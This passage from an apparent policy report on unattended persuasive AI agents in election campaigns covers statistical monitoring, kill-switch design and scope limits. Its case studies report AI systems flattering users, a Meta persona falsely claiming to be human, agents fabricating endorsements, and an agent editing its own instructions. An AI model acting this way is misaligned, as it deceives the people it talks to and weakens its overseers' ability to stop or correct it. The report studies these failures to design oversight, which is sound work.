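A classifier can reveal a trend even if most of its alarms are false. The sequential probability ratio test, which the statistician Abraham Wald developed during the Second World War, is an efficient way to detect one. The deployer updates a score after every conversation and stops the test when the score crosses one of two thresholds, rather than waiting for a fixed number of results.

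Suppose 0.1 per cent of conversations are normally harmful, and the deployer wants to know whether this has risen to 1 per cent. Each conversation changes the score by the natural logarithm of a ratio, which is the probability of its result at the higher rate divided by the probability at the normal rate. A harmful conversation adds ln(0.01/0.001) = 2.303. A harmless one adds ln(0.99/0.999) = −0.00905, so the score falls slightly.

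The positions of the lines depend on the mistakes the deployer will accept. With a 1 per cent risk of a false alarm and a 5 per cent risk of missing a real rise, they are:

Upper line (the agent is worse): ln(0.95/0.01) = 4.554

Lower line (the agent is normal): ln(0.05/0.99) = −2.986

If the agent has become worse, the score reaches the upper line 95 per cent of the time and the lower line 5 per cent of the time. Its average final value is 0.95 × 4.554 − 0.05 × 2.986 = 4.177. With perfect labels, the average gain per conversation is 0.01 × 2.303 − 0.99 × 0.00905 = 0.01407. Dividing 4.177 by 0.01407 gives an average of about 297 conversations before the score reaches either line.

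The classifier from the earlier example needs far more. It flags 0.001 × 0.95 + 0.999 × 0.01 = 1.094 per cent of conversations when the agent is normal, and 0.01 × 0.95 + 0.99 × 0.01 = 1.94 per cent when the agent is worse. The remaining steps are the same.

| Step | Perfect labels | Classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged when the agent is normal | 0.1% | 1.094% |
| Flagged when the agent is worse | 1% | 1.94% |
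| Score for a flagged conversation | +2.303 | +0.573 |
| Score for an unflagged conversation | −0.00905 | −0.00859 |
| Average gain per conversation when the agent is worse | 0.01407 | 0.00269 |
| Average number of conversations needed | 297 | About 1,550 |
| Harmful conversations in that time | 3 | About 16 |

(Wald's formula ignores how far the final result carries the score past the line, so the true averages are somewhat higher, especially with perfect labels.)

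At Vector Political's rate of 100 to 150 conversations a day, reaching 1,550 would take 10 to 16 days. The busier Wisconsin agent would have needed about three days. Either delay could be serious just before an election.

The classifier is slow to detect a tenfold rise in harm because most of its alarms come from harmless conversations, so the rise less than doubles the number of alarms. Reducing false alarms therefore helps much more than catching the last few harmful cases. A classifier that caught every harmful conversation but still wrongly flagged 1 per cent of harmless ones would need about 1,420 conversations to detect the rise, while one that caught 95 per cent and wrongly flagged only 0.1 per cent would need about 460.

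All of this assumes that one harmful conversation does not make the next more likely to be harmful, and that the classifier's mistakes are also independent of each other. Real campaigns often break these assumptions. One wrong line in the shared material can make 50 answers wrong in an afternoon, and a news story can lead hundreds of voters to use a phrase that confuses the classifier. When false alarms cluster, the test has a more than 1 per cent chance of stopping an agent that is working properly.

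The deployer also has to know the classifier's error rates. If its false-alarm rate rose from 1 per cent to 1.85 per cent, that would add as many alarms as a tenfold rise in harm. Somebody needs to read a random sample of conversations now and then, including unflagged ones, to keep the estimates of those rates up to date.

In continuous monitoring, the deployer has to restart the test each time the score reaches the lower line. A healthy agent would complete about 23 tests in 30,000 conversations, with roughly a one in five chance of at least one false alarm. A fault also takes longer to detect if it begins after the score has fallen.

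The test detects common faults much sooner. If every claim were labelled correctly, it would need about 70 claims, or a dozen average conversations, to distinguish the 16 per cent inaccuracy rate in the average condition of the *Science* experiments from the 30 per cent estimated for the most persuasive agent. Detection would take longer in practice because real fact-checkers make mistakes and claims in the same conversation aren't independent. But a campaign could plausibly discover a bad model update within a day or two.

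When a question has a known answer, the deployer can check the agent's reply without statistics. Every ten minutes, software can ask the agent what time the polls close and compare the reply with the election office's website. A wrong closing time might then last ten minutes instead of a day. The check covers only the questions somebody thought to include, and the agent may answer differently when a voter words the question another way.

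Monitoring can detect a change without explaining it. In conversations that users had rated, Sharma and colleagues found that moderate or severe disempowerment potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025. The timing roughly matched the release of new Claude models, but the overall increase was gradual and different people may have started leaving ratings, so the researchers could not separate the causes. A deployer in that position may have to decide whether to stop the agent before knowing what went wrong.

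### Detection without action

An alarm protects people only if it leads to an effective response. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Wen and colleagues, 2026) traced how errors spread through 95 failed attempts by teams of AI agents to complete tasks such as answering research questions. The typical error entered less than a fifth of the way through, so there was usually time to correct it. In 72 per cent of the attempts, the record contained evidence against the error before the failure, and in 88 per cent of those no agent acted on it. Something flagged a problem in 31 per cent of the attempts, but no response removed the error. The sample contains only failures, so it leaves out every case in which an alarm prevented one. An AI model did the annotation, and the agents were not trying to persuade anyone.

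The lawsuit *Raine v. OpenAI* concerns a far more serious alleged failure to act. Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT, and his parents sued OpenAI that August. The case is relevant because software was monitoring conversations that no live operator was supervising, although ChatGPT isn't a persuasive agent as defined here.

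*Breaking Down the Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (Hendrix, 2025) quotes the complaint by Adam Raine's family, which alleges that OpenAI's systems flagged 377 messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50 per cent confidence and 23 with more than 90 per cent. The number flagged allegedly rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. Yet an image Adam sent on the day he died allegedly scored 0 per cent for self-harm risk. The family also alleges that ChatGPT sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not (Fortune, 2025). Adam's father, Matthew Raine (2025), told the US Senate that OpenAI does not call parents or the authorities in such cases.

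OpenAI denies that ChatGPT caused the death. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's argument that the chatbot directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had described having suicidal thoughts for years before he used it. IBTimes UK's *Adam Raine* reports that OpenAI also blamed "misuse", citing terms that forbid teenagers to use ChatGPT without a parent's permission and forbid anyone to discuss self-harm with it. OpenAI objects in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the complaint quoted selected parts of the chats, and says it gave the court the transcripts.

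The two accounts are partly compatible, because even if ChatGPT urged Adam to seek help more than 100 times, it kept talking to him afterwards. Information Age reports that OpenAI acknowledged its safeguards sometimes "did not behave as intended", especially as conversations grew longer. In an amended complaint in October 2025, the family also alleged that OpenAI had relaxed its self-harm safeguards in the months before Adam's death (Ostrovsky, 2025).

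No court has yet settled these disputes, so the numbers of flagged messages are still allegations. A Superior Court of California (2026) order lists *Raine* among several cases against OpenAI that the court has coordinated. Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026) reports that plaintiffs' lawyers expected at least 50 such suits in July and that the litigation could last for years. The judge approved a leadership team for the plaintiffs in August, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reports 33 coordinated suits by 1 December.

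If they are right, the pattern should have been easier to recognise than any single message. One score above 90 per cent could be a mistake, but 23 from the same person are much harder to dismiss, unless something about how that person writes causes the same error every time. A weekly count would have shown the rise, and an image check that took account of the earlier messages might not have scored the last image at zero.

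The complaint covers only one person, though, so it doesn't show how many others had similar alarms without being in danger. According to Raine, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has estimated that 1,500 people a week could be discussing suicide with ChatGPT before killing themselves. ChatGPT had more than 900 million weekly users by February 2026, so that would be about 1 person in 600,000. If the classifier in the earlier example assessed each user once a week, it would flag about 9 million other people. Many of them might also need help, but no company could telephone 9 million families every week. Requiring several high-confidence alarms over a few weeks would make the list much shorter, but the company would react later.

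OpenAI's *An update on our mental health-related work* (2026) describes new tests that simulate long conversations about mental health. Parents who use OpenAI's parental controls receive safety notifications, and the company planned to let adults name a trusted contact for it to alert. These alerts can bring in someone who knows the user. A campaign that texts strangers has no such contact, so when its agent detects signs that would trigger an alert, it may have to end the conversation and offer a human contact.

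## What must a kill switch do when nobody is watching?

Ending a conversation protects only the person in it. If the fault is in the model, or in material that every conversation draws on, the agent will keep repeating it to other people until something stops the whole deployment. A live operator who recognises the pattern can shut the deployment down by hand. Without one, the deployer has to decide in advance what will trigger a shutdown, how much of the deployment it will cover and who may restart the agent.

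### Five ways to stop an agent

| What stops | Who or what triggers it | Rough time to take effect | What it leaves undone |
|---|---|---|---|
| One person's contact with the agent | That person, by replying "stop" | Seconds, if the software understands the reply | Everyone else's conversations, and anything the person already believes |
| One conversation | A check on that conversation | Seconds | The same fault in other conversations |
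| The whole deployment | A trip condition | Under a minute | The cause of the fault, and people already misled |
| The faulty version | The deployer, by restoring an earlier one | Minutes to a day or more | Notes the faulty version made, and people already misled |
| The deployer's access | A platform or the model's supplier | Minutes after somebody decides, which may take days | Copies of the agent that run through another company |

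Whatever legal right people have to leave a conversation, a voter who believes a wrong closing time has no reason to use it.

To halt the whole deployment, a kill switch has to stop queued messages as well as the model. The agent may have written replies that the texting company hasn't delivered yet, and the campaign may have scheduled follow-ups for the next morning. If the switch turns off only the model, those messages still go out.

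A deployer can restore an earlier version of the agent only if they have kept a copy of it, including its instructions, documents and notes about people. Restoring it may be impossible if the supplier has retired the old model.

A platform or supplier can act when the deployer is asleep or unwilling, but it may act late or see only part of the problem. Reddit banned the Zurich researchers' accounts after their experiment was over. The deployer of the agent MJ Rathbun switched between several companies' models, so losing access to one might not have stopped the agent.

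None of these measures can recall a message after somebody has read it. Shi and DiFranzo (2026), in *When Agents Act Unwatched*, point out that a programmer can undo an agent's changes to a code repository, while a message it sent stays public. They examined 63 public papers and documents about AI agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what an agent had done, 2 clearly showed a way to recover from its mistakes, and 1 clearly showed a way for people to challenge its actions. The sample wasn't representative, and companies may have controls they don't publish, but a deployer who wants to send corrections will probably have to build a way to do so. The simplest is to label every message with the version of the model and instructions that produced it, so that staff can find everyone who received a message from a faulty version.

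### How many people a fault reaches

The damage depends on how busy the agent is and on three delays, which together make up the exposure window:

People reached = conversations per hour × (detection time + decision time + stopping time)

Suppose an agent starts 1,000 conversations an hour and a fault begins one evening. Software takes 1.5 hours to detect it, about the time this agent would need to hold the 1,550 conversations that Wald's test required with an imperfect classifier. The alarm goes to a manager who is asleep and doesn't make a decision for eight hours, and stopping the agent then takes a minute.

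| Arrangement | Detection | Decision | Stopping | People reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A manager decides in the morning | 1.5 hours | 8 hours | 1 minute | 9,517 |
| Software stops the agent | 1.5 hours | None | 1 minute | 1,517 |
| Software stops the agent and detects the fault twice as fast | 45 minutes | None | 1 minute | 767 |

The automatic stop spares 8,000 people, or 84 per cent of the total, because nobody has to wait for a human to decide to stop the agent after the alarm. The agent reaches the other 1,500 before the alarm, so only faster detection can reduce that number.

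Not everyone the agent reaches is harmed. If the fault occurs in one conversation in fifty, about 190 people encounter it when a manager has to decide to stop the agent, and about 30 when the software stops it automatically. The calculation also assumes that conversations arrive at a steady rate, though fewer people text a campaign at 3 a.m.

At lower volumes, an automatic stop may make little difference. Vector Political's agents would take 10 to 16 days to hold 1,550 conversations, so waiting eight hours for a decision would lengthen the exposure window by only 2 or 3 per cent. A campaign of that size would benefit far more from better detection.

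### Where the time went in three failures

A deployer with nobody on duty should expect to do worse than the following three companies, which all had staff watching when their systems failed. In April 2025 OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o that flattered ChatGPT's users. In July 2025 Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, praised Hitler in public replies on the social network X. In August 2012 a software fault cost the American stockbroker Knight Capital more than $460 million. None of these systems was a persuasive agent as defined here.

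The times below come from OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), xAI's *Update on where has @grok been* (2025) and, for Knight, the US Securities and Exchange Commission's order *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013). Knight settled the case without admitting or denying the findings.

| | GPT-4o | Grok (Pacific time) | Knight Capital (Eastern time) |
|---|---|---|---|
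| Fault starts reaching people | Thursday 24 April | 7 July, about 11 p.m. | 1 August, 9:30 a.m. |
| Staff notice | By Sunday 27 April | Morning of 8 July | When the market opens |
| First attempt to contain it | Late Sunday night | About 3:13 p.m. | During the next 45 minutes, making it worse |
| Fault stops | About Tuesday 29 April | About 3:13 p.m. | About 10:15 a.m. |

#### GPT-4o

The slowest step at OpenAI was noticing the problem. The new version had done well in most tests, and the small group of users who tried it before launch liked it. Some expert testers felt that its behaviour was slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy (telling people what they want to hear), and it released the update based on the other results. The model then validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

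An automatic stop could have replaced only the decision on Sunday, so it would have cut hours at most from more than four days of exposure. It also might not have worked. OpenAI thinks that training the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings contributed to the flattery, so if those ratings had triggered the stop, the faulty version could have scored as an improvement.

OpenAI had both a quick remedy and a thorough one. Late on Sunday it changed ChatGPT's standing instructions, which by its account removed much of the harm. On Monday it began restoring the earlier model, which took about 24 hours to keep the service stable. A deployer with only the slow remedy would have left the fault running for another day, long enough for the agent in the example to reach up to 24,000 more people. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. If even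 1% of them got the flattering version, it would have reached 5 million people.

#### Grok

Grok's fault came from an update that accidentally added obsolete instructions. xAI traced it to three lines. One described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", and the others told it to match the tone of the post it was answering and to be engaging. When a thread contained hate speech, Grok tended to join in. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that it called itself "MechaHitler".

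xAI staff saw bad replies in the morning and immediately began running experiments to find out which lines were responsible. They disabled Grok on X only in the afternoon, 16 hours after the update. xAI doesn't say exactly when staff noticed the replies. If it was between 6 a.m. and noon, detection took 7 to 13 hours and the decision to disable Grok took another 3 to 9, so stopping it immediately would have shortened the incident by 20 to 57 per cent.

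A deployer can stop an agent without knowing what is wrong with it. xAI did not need Grok to keep posting while it investigated. It later tested its repair by simulating the posts and threads that had set off the bad replies, and it could have looked for the cause in the same way. Early explanations are also unreliable. Musk wrote on 9 July that Grok had been too compliant with users' prompts, and xAI gave its account of the obsolete instructions two days later.

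The stop was also incomplete. PinkNews' *Musk’s AI firm forced to delete chatbot posts* (2025) describes it as a restriction that still let Grok answer with images but not text. About three hours after the time xAI gives for the shutdown, Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s xAI Working to Remove Grok’s ‘Inappropriate’ Posts* (2025) reported that the company was still working to take posts down. A campaign can't delete texts from voters' phones the way X could delete those posts.

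In May, somebody changed Grok's instructions without permission, and it began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in answers to unrelated questions. xAI then promised a team to watch around the clock for problems its automatic systems missed, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. It isn't clear whether that team was working by July. In the *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (Office of Senator Hickenlooper, 2025), members of Congress asked what safety tests xAI completes before it updates Grok. Grok's replies were public, and xAI credited X's users with helping it find problems. The deployer of a text agent would have less of that help because the agent's mistakes are private.

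#### Knight Capital

Knight noticed the fault in its trading system almost immediately but still couldn't stop it. Before the market opened on 1 August 2012, the firm had installed new code on seven of the eight servers that sent its orders to the stock exchanges. A technician missed the eighth, which still held a feature Knight had stopped using in 2003. The feature originally stopped trading once a customer's order was filled, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that tracked how much had been filled and didn't retest the feature. When the new orders triggered it, it kept trading. Knight's system made 4 million trades from 212 customer orders in 45 minutes.

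Knight's systems had sent staff 97 emails about the error before trading began, starting at 8:01 a.m. Nobody had designed them as alarms, and staff generally didn't read them. At 9:30 senior employees saw large holdings accumulating in one of the firm's accounts. Their monitoring screen didn't show the account's limit, raised no automatic alerts and lagged when trading was heavy. The firm had no procedure for deciding when to disconnect the system.

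The technology staff tried to repair the system while it was trading. They removed the new code from the seven servers that were working properly, which activated the old feature on those servers too. Restoring an earlier version can therefore do harm if the deployer hasn't stopped the agent first and doesn't know which part is faulty.

Knight's account had a $2 million limit, but the firm hadn't connected that limit to the software that sent the orders. In 45 minutes, Knight built up about $6.65 billion in unwanted positions, an average of more than $2 million a second. An automatic stop tied to the limit would have halted the orders almost at once.

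### What trading rules require

Knight was already subject to a rule meant to prevent this. The SEC's *Risk Management Controls for Brokers or Dealers With Market Access* (2010) requires brokers to have controls that block erroneous orders, and orders above preset financial limits, before they reach the market. Knight's own review had concluded that the firm complied, but it mostly listed the firm's existing controls and confirmed that they worked, without considering what would happen if the order system malfunctioned. A campaign that asks its vendor only whether the agent has a kill switch could get the same false reassurance.

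The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017) requires firms that trade by algorithm to have "kill functionality", the ability to cancel any or all of their outstanding orders immediately. According to *Kill functionality* (2017), by the EU's financial markets regulator, ESMA, a firm may combine several switches and procedures, provided that one decision is enough to withdraw all its orders or any subset of them. The requirement covers only unfilled orders, which are the equivalent of an agent's queued messages.

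These rules are good evidence of what regulators consider necessary and weaker evidence of how well the switches work. National supervisors have also applied the rules differently. ESMA (2026) published a briefing in February to reduce the differences in governance, testing, outsourcing and order limits.

### Designing the switch for an agent

European firms must set limits on a trading algorithm before it starts trading. Deployers should likewise decide what will trip the kill switch before the agent starts running, because a campaign will be least willing to stop its agent in the last days before an election. OpenAI's launch shows how easily encouraging numbers outweigh a doubt when nobody has agreed beforehand that such doubts count. The company has since committed to blocking launches over such doubts even when the numbers look good.

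A kill switch is easier to build for trading than for a persuasive agent, because software can count orders exactly. The European trading rules require alerts within five seconds. The conditions for stopping a persuasive agent mostly depend on imperfect judgements about what is false or harmful.

One trading limit avoids such judgements. After a preset number of repeated executions, the system must switch itself off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. An agent could similarly stop after every 2,000 conversations until somebody has read a sample. This would cap the number of conversations a fault affected even if the monitors missed it, as long as the reader recognised it. But the agent in the example would need a review every two hours, so the deployer would have to employ night staff or let the agent stop at night.

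The switch must also be out of the agent's reach. A line in its instructions telling it to stop when asked is not enough, because a new model may follow the line differently and an agent like MJ Rathbun can edit it. The stop belongs in the software that delivers the messages, which can refuse to send anything the agent writes. SEC guidance says American brokers must generally keep their controls under their own "direct and exclusive control". In Europe, a firm that gives clients direct access to the market must be able to cut those clients off, and only the firm may be able to change the limits on their orders. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/584* (2017) also requires trading venues to have their own kill function, for use when a member can't delete its own orders. For campaigns, the obvious equivalent of the trading venue is the texting platform, which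 can block messages even if the campaign's software has crashed and nobody at the campaign answers the phone.

A crashed monitor raises no alarms, so it looks the same as a monitor whose agent is working perfectly. The delivery software should therefore require a regular signal from the monitor and stop sending if none arrives for, say, five minutes. If the monitor is reliable, this will interrupt little sending. A monitor that works 99.9 per cent of the time is down for about 43 minutes a month.

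Deployers also need to practise shutting the agent down. European trading firms must test their shutdown arrangements every year and check periodically that staff with enough authority can reach each other outside trading hours. A six-month campaign may end before a yearly drill comes round, so its staff could instead put a wrong closing time into a test copy of the agent one night, let it text their own phones, and record how long the alarm, the decision and the last queued message each took. These measurements would replace the guesses in the exposure calculation. Staff must keep the test data out of the real system. In October 2011 one of Knight's trading desks kept using test data after a weekend disaster drill, and the firm lost nearly $7.5 million.

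Anyone on the staff should be able to stop the agent, but only a named person should be able to restart it. Otherwise somebody in a hurry may switch it back on with the fault still there. The named person shouldn't be the one under most pressure to keep the agent running. European trading firms must assign real-time monitoring both to the trader in charge and to people who don't report to that trader. A campaign could leave the restart to its lawyer instead of the manager responsible for winning over voters, and require evidence that somebody has found the fault and tested the repair.

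### The cost of stopping for nothing

The named person also has to sleep, so an automatic stop could leave the agent off for the whole eight-hour wait in the example, and about 8,000 people would get no answer. If the fault would have come up in one in fifty of their conversations, the stop spares 160 people a wrong answer. Stopping the agent is worthwhile if a wrong answer is more than 50 times as bad as no answer, or more than 100 times as bad if half the stops are false alarms.

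An agent that promotes a candidate can probably meet that standard, because a voter loses almost nothing by missing one of its arguments. A voter loses more when a question about where to vote goes unanswered, but the fallback message can link to the election office, which is better than silence and safer than the agent's answer.

False stops could still be frequent. On the earlier assumptions, Wald's test has about a one in five chance of stopping a healthy agent within 30,000 conversations. At 1,000 conversations an hour, that takes 30 hours, so the test would stop a healthy agent about once every five or six days. Staff who have to restart it each time may well raise the threshold or disconnect the switch.

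It would help if the first alarm stopped only part of the agent. If the alarm concerns polling places, the software can block that subject and leave the rest running. If the cause is unknown, it can stop new conversations and limit open ones to approved replies while someone investigates. xAI disabled Grok on X without affecting its other services. But a partial stop protects people only if the deployer has located the fault correctly, so a second alarm should stop the whole agent.

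Shutting an agent down suddenly may hurt people who rely on it for support, even if its advice was poor. OpenAI acknowledges that many people rely on its models in their daily lives, and it replaced the flattering version of GPT-4o without taking ChatGPT offline. NEDA had less to fall back on when it withdrew Tessa, because it was also closing its helpline.

European trading firms must be able to shut down an algorithm without causing disorder in the market. A deployer whose agent supports vulnerable people has a similar duty to shut it down safely for them. Before launch, the deployer needs a simpler, staff-tested version to fall back on, such as Tessa's expert-written replies, and a human contact who will answer.

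## Which scope limits reduce the harm?

Scope limits keep an agent out of situations it handles badly. A deployer can use them alongside a kill switch, which stops the agent after it has gone wrong. Engineers restrict self-driving vehicles in a similar way, and two of their ideas help in designing limits for a conversation.

### Operating conditions and a safe state

The first idea is the operational design domain, the conditions in which engineers have designed a vehicle's automation to work, such as places, weather, time of day and type of road. SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021) gives the example of a lorry that may drive only by day, on specified roads between a seaport and a distribution centre 30 miles away.

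The second is the minimal risk condition, a stable, stopped state that reduces the risk of a crash when a trip can't or shouldn't continue. At level 3 of driving automation, a human has to be ready to take over and bring the vehicle to that state. At level 4, the system must always be able to get there by itself. A car that can pull over where there is a hard shoulder, but needs a driver where there isn't one, is therefore still level 3.

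An unattended agent has to meet the level 4 standard. A product such as IONCandidate, which passes difficult conversations to a staffer, is closer to level 3 and depends on somebody being available. If it keeps texting at 3 a.m., when the staff have gone home, it is a level 3 system running without anyone to take over.

A deployer also has to decide what counts as safe. Stanford Center for Internet and Society (2022) points out that SAE's definition risks becoming circular, because if the safe state is whatever the system can manage at the time, every system that stops at all will reach it. Suppose a collision with a deer destroys a car's sensors, and the car stops in a lane of moving traffic because it can no longer tell whether the path to the shoulder is clear. That may be the best it can do, but the automation has still failed, because a car that otherwise works is expected to reach the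 shoulder when the road is open.

If an agent simply goes silent when a voter mentions suicide, it has failed. The deployer should first work out what the person needs, and then whether the software can provide it. A persuasive agent is in its fallback state when it has stopped arguing and writes nothing new, the person has received a message from staff saying that the automated conversation is over and where to get help, and no scheduled follow-up will reopen the conversation. Someone must answer the help number. Staff should write the message beforehand, and the delivery software should send it, because the model itself may have failed.

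| Why the agent stops | What the person should get | A stop that falls short |
|---|---|---|
| A question outside its subjects | A plain statement that it can't answer, and a staff contact | A vague reply and another argument for the candidate |
| A question about how to vote | A link to the election office | An answer from the campaign's own files |
| Signs of a crisis | A crisis line, and no more campaign messages | Silence |
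| A wish to leave | One confirmation | An attempt to change the person's mind |
| A failure of the model or monitor | A stored message | Silence |

Under guidance from the University of York, developers of a self-driving vehicle have to demonstrate that it operates safely within the conditions set for it, detects when those conditions no longer hold, and then reaches a safe state. Developers who can't demonstrate this may have to narrow the conditions further.

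It is much harder to detect that an agent has left its limits in a conversation than on the road. A car can compare its position with a map, but a voter can deliberately lead the agent off topic, or go from property tax to a dying parent in one text. Stopping also achieves less, because a parked car is fairly harmless while a voter goes on believing what the agent said. Self-driving cars therefore offer a good way to specify the limits, but no evidence that they protect anyone in conversation, and they support a fallback state only by analogy.

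### Topics and approved claims

The deployer can restrict an agent to certain subjects or, more strictly, to claims that staff have checked. An instruction to stay on topic is the weakest restriction, because the model might not follow it. The strictest is software that lets the agent choose only among answers that people have written, as Tessa did before its upgrade.

The large persuasion experiments provide fairly direct evidence for limiting how many claims an agent makes. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that an agent with every setting chosen for persuasion would make roughly 200,000 inaccurate claims over 30,000 conversations, compared with 27,000 in the average condition. A text-message campaign's totals would be lower because the messages are short. The researchers varied the models and their instructions but did not impose a limit on claims. Still, asking for fewer claims seems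 likely to produce fewer errors.

Scope limits make the agent less persuasive. Lin's pro-Poilievre model, for example, lost most of its effect when it had to avoid facts. An agent held to a strict list of approved answers also can't answer questions nobody anticipated, and answering those is much of the reason for using a language model. A campaign could reasonably require fixed answers about voting and the candidate's stated positions, and let the model write the rest. Even then, an error in an approved answer would reach everyone who asked that question.

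### Claims to be human

In March 2025 Thongbue Wongbandue, a 76-year-old from New Jersey, set off to meet "Big sis Billie", a Meta chatbot persona he had been talking to on Facebook Messenger. He had had a stroke some years before and had recently got lost in his own neighbourhood. Horwitz (2025) reports in *Meta's flirty AI chatbot invited a retiree to New York*, a Reuters investigation, that he repeatedly asked whether Billie was real. The chatbot assured him that it was, and gave him a New York address and a door code. He fell while hurrying to the train in the dark, and died after three days on life support.

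A notice at the top of the chat disclosed that Billie was an AI, but the chatbot's first few texts pushed it off the screen. The letters "AI" also appeared in small type under Billie's name, and a blue tick, which Meta uses to mark a profile as authentic, appeared beside the profile picture. Meta's internal rules for its chatbots ran to more than 200 pages but did not restrict them from claiming to be real people or proposing to meet users. Four months after the death, a Reuters reporter found that Meta's personas were still doing both.

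Wongbandue's daughter thinks an honest answer would probably have deterred him. Nobody can be sure, since even his wife and daughter couldn't talk him out of the trip. Meta built Billie as a companion, not to persuade people of a position, so the case shows that a false identity can be dangerous but not how dangerous it is in campaigns.

Still, it shows why disclosure and a ban on false claims are separate limits. Billie had disclosure but no ban on false claims. The ban is easier to enforce, because a message check can catch a claim to be human. The ban would also have stopped the invented jobs and experiences in the Zurich researchers' Reddit comments. The evidence that disclosure reduces persuasion is weaker. Sponsorship labels made little difference to what shoppers chose, and the voters in Lin's experiments knew that an AI was trying to persuade them. But disclosure does let people decide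 whether to talk to a machine, and some states require it.

Josh Justice, who runs the texting company Peerly, told Javaid that a disclaimer makes AI texting much better but "defeats the purpose" of it. If Justice is right, disclosure makes the texts far less effective, but a deployer can hardly use that to justify leaving out the disclaimer to the people who would be deceived. The ban should affect an honest campaign very little, unless its agent writes in the candidate's voice. That agent would have to write "the candidate supports" instead of "I support".

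### Minors and people in crisis

An age limit would not have protected Wongbandue. In Tech Policy Press' *Experts React to Reuters Reports on Meta’s AI Chatbot Policies* (2025), Robert Mahari of Stanford argues that anyone who is lonely is potentially vulnerable, and worries that policymakers will rely too heavily on age checks.

Persuasive agents need to exclude children, many of whom use chatbots. A letter to Meta from Senator Edward Markey cites a Common Sense Media survey in which 72 per cent of teenagers had used an AI companion. A campaign that texts registered voters starts with a list of adults, but it can't tell who is using the phone, and a teenager who wants to keep talking can lie about their age.

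Software has to recognise a crisis from the conversation. Sometimes the signs are plain. Wongbandue, for example, told the chatbot in often garbled messages that he had had a stroke and was confused. If 1 person in 300 is severely vulnerable, as in the Claude conversations that Sharma and colleagues studied, a campaign of 30,000 conversations would include 100 such people. The classifier in the earlier example would identify 95 of them and wrongly exclude about 300 others.

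This mistake would do a campaign little harm, since 1 per cent of its audience would get a human contact instead of an argument. But if an agent that supports people with eating disorders followed the same rule, it could shut out the people it exists to help. The 95 per cent figure is also an assumption, and a few short texts may give the software too little information. The software will miss people who never mention their difficulties, and others may mention them only after the agent has been trying to persuade them for some time.

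### Conversation length

In February 2023, Microsoft capped the length of chats with its new Bing chatbot, which sometimes went off topic or gave rude replies. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge* that very long sessions could confuse the model. It limited users to 5 turns per session and 50 per day, where a turn is one question and one reply. After each session, users had to clear the conversation and start again.

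Microsoft said that the vast majority of people found their answers within 5 turns and that only about 1 per cent of conversations had 50 or more messages. Users still objected. Microsoft soon raised the caps to 6 and 60, according to Windows Central's *Microsoft raises chat limits on Bing, plans to increase cap even further*, and then to 10 and 120, according to its *Everything new for Bing*. Microsoft's notice did not include counts of bad replies before and after the cap. The episode shows that a company can impose such a limit overnight, but it provides little evidence of how well the limit works, and even less for today's models.

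Newer evidence is mixed. In most of the Claude conversations with a risk of distorting reality, the potential for harm grew over time, and OpenAI has acknowledged that its safeguards became less reliable in long chats. Axios' *AI is still getting things wrong, more confidently than ever* (2026) describes a Harvard study in which consultants at Boston Consulting Group challenged mistakes in a model's output. The model responded with what the researchers called "persuasion bombing" instead of correcting itself, and the more people pushed back, the more it tried techniques such as flattery.

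In *Does My Chatbot Have an Agenda?*, Yun, Taranova and Wang (2026) had 22 adults talk for a month to a companion chatbot. The participants didn't know at first that it had conversational goals. Some felt pushed when it kept digging into a subject, and felt it was taking over when it changed the subject.

Lin's models, however, became more accurate with each message, so a cap of one or two replies would have cut off the most accurate ones. A short conversation can also do great harm. The full transcript of Wongbandue's chats with Billie is only about a thousand words long.

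Wang and colleagues analysed 95 failed attempts by task-performing agents. The typical error entered early and took a median of two thirds of the attempt to become visible. This is only an analogy for persuasive agents, but if they behave similarly, a cap will limit how long an agent builds on its errors without preventing most of them.

The most defensible cap on conversation length is probably the longest conversation the deployer has tested. Based on Vector Political's figures, a limit of ten texts would cut short at most one conversation in five. The Harvard result suggests that the agent should also drop a point after a person has disagreed twice on it. Either limit also needs a daily total, because otherwise the person can begin again. Bing's original caps allowed ten full sessions a day.

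### Who starts the conversation

AI Village is a public experiment by the non-profit Sage, in which AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue open-ended goals. In late 2025, four Claude models in the experiment tried to send about 300 emails to charities and games journalists within two weeks. Tekofsky reports in AI Village's own account, *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, that most of the emails contained factual errors or fabrications. The agents had also made up most of the addresses, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone.

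Some of these emails asked charities to support a tool for checking whether people qualify for benefits, so the agents were trying to persuade strangers without human review. One charity, Heifer International, declined. An agent told the others that the reply was "social proof", and over dozens of emails the agents turned the refusal into a claim that Heifer had validated the tool and was deploying it worldwide. When the agents promoted a puzzle game instead, most began fairly accurately and started inventing things after 5 to 10 emails. Gemini 2.5 Pro's seven emails were all truthful, though seven may have been too few for this to happen.

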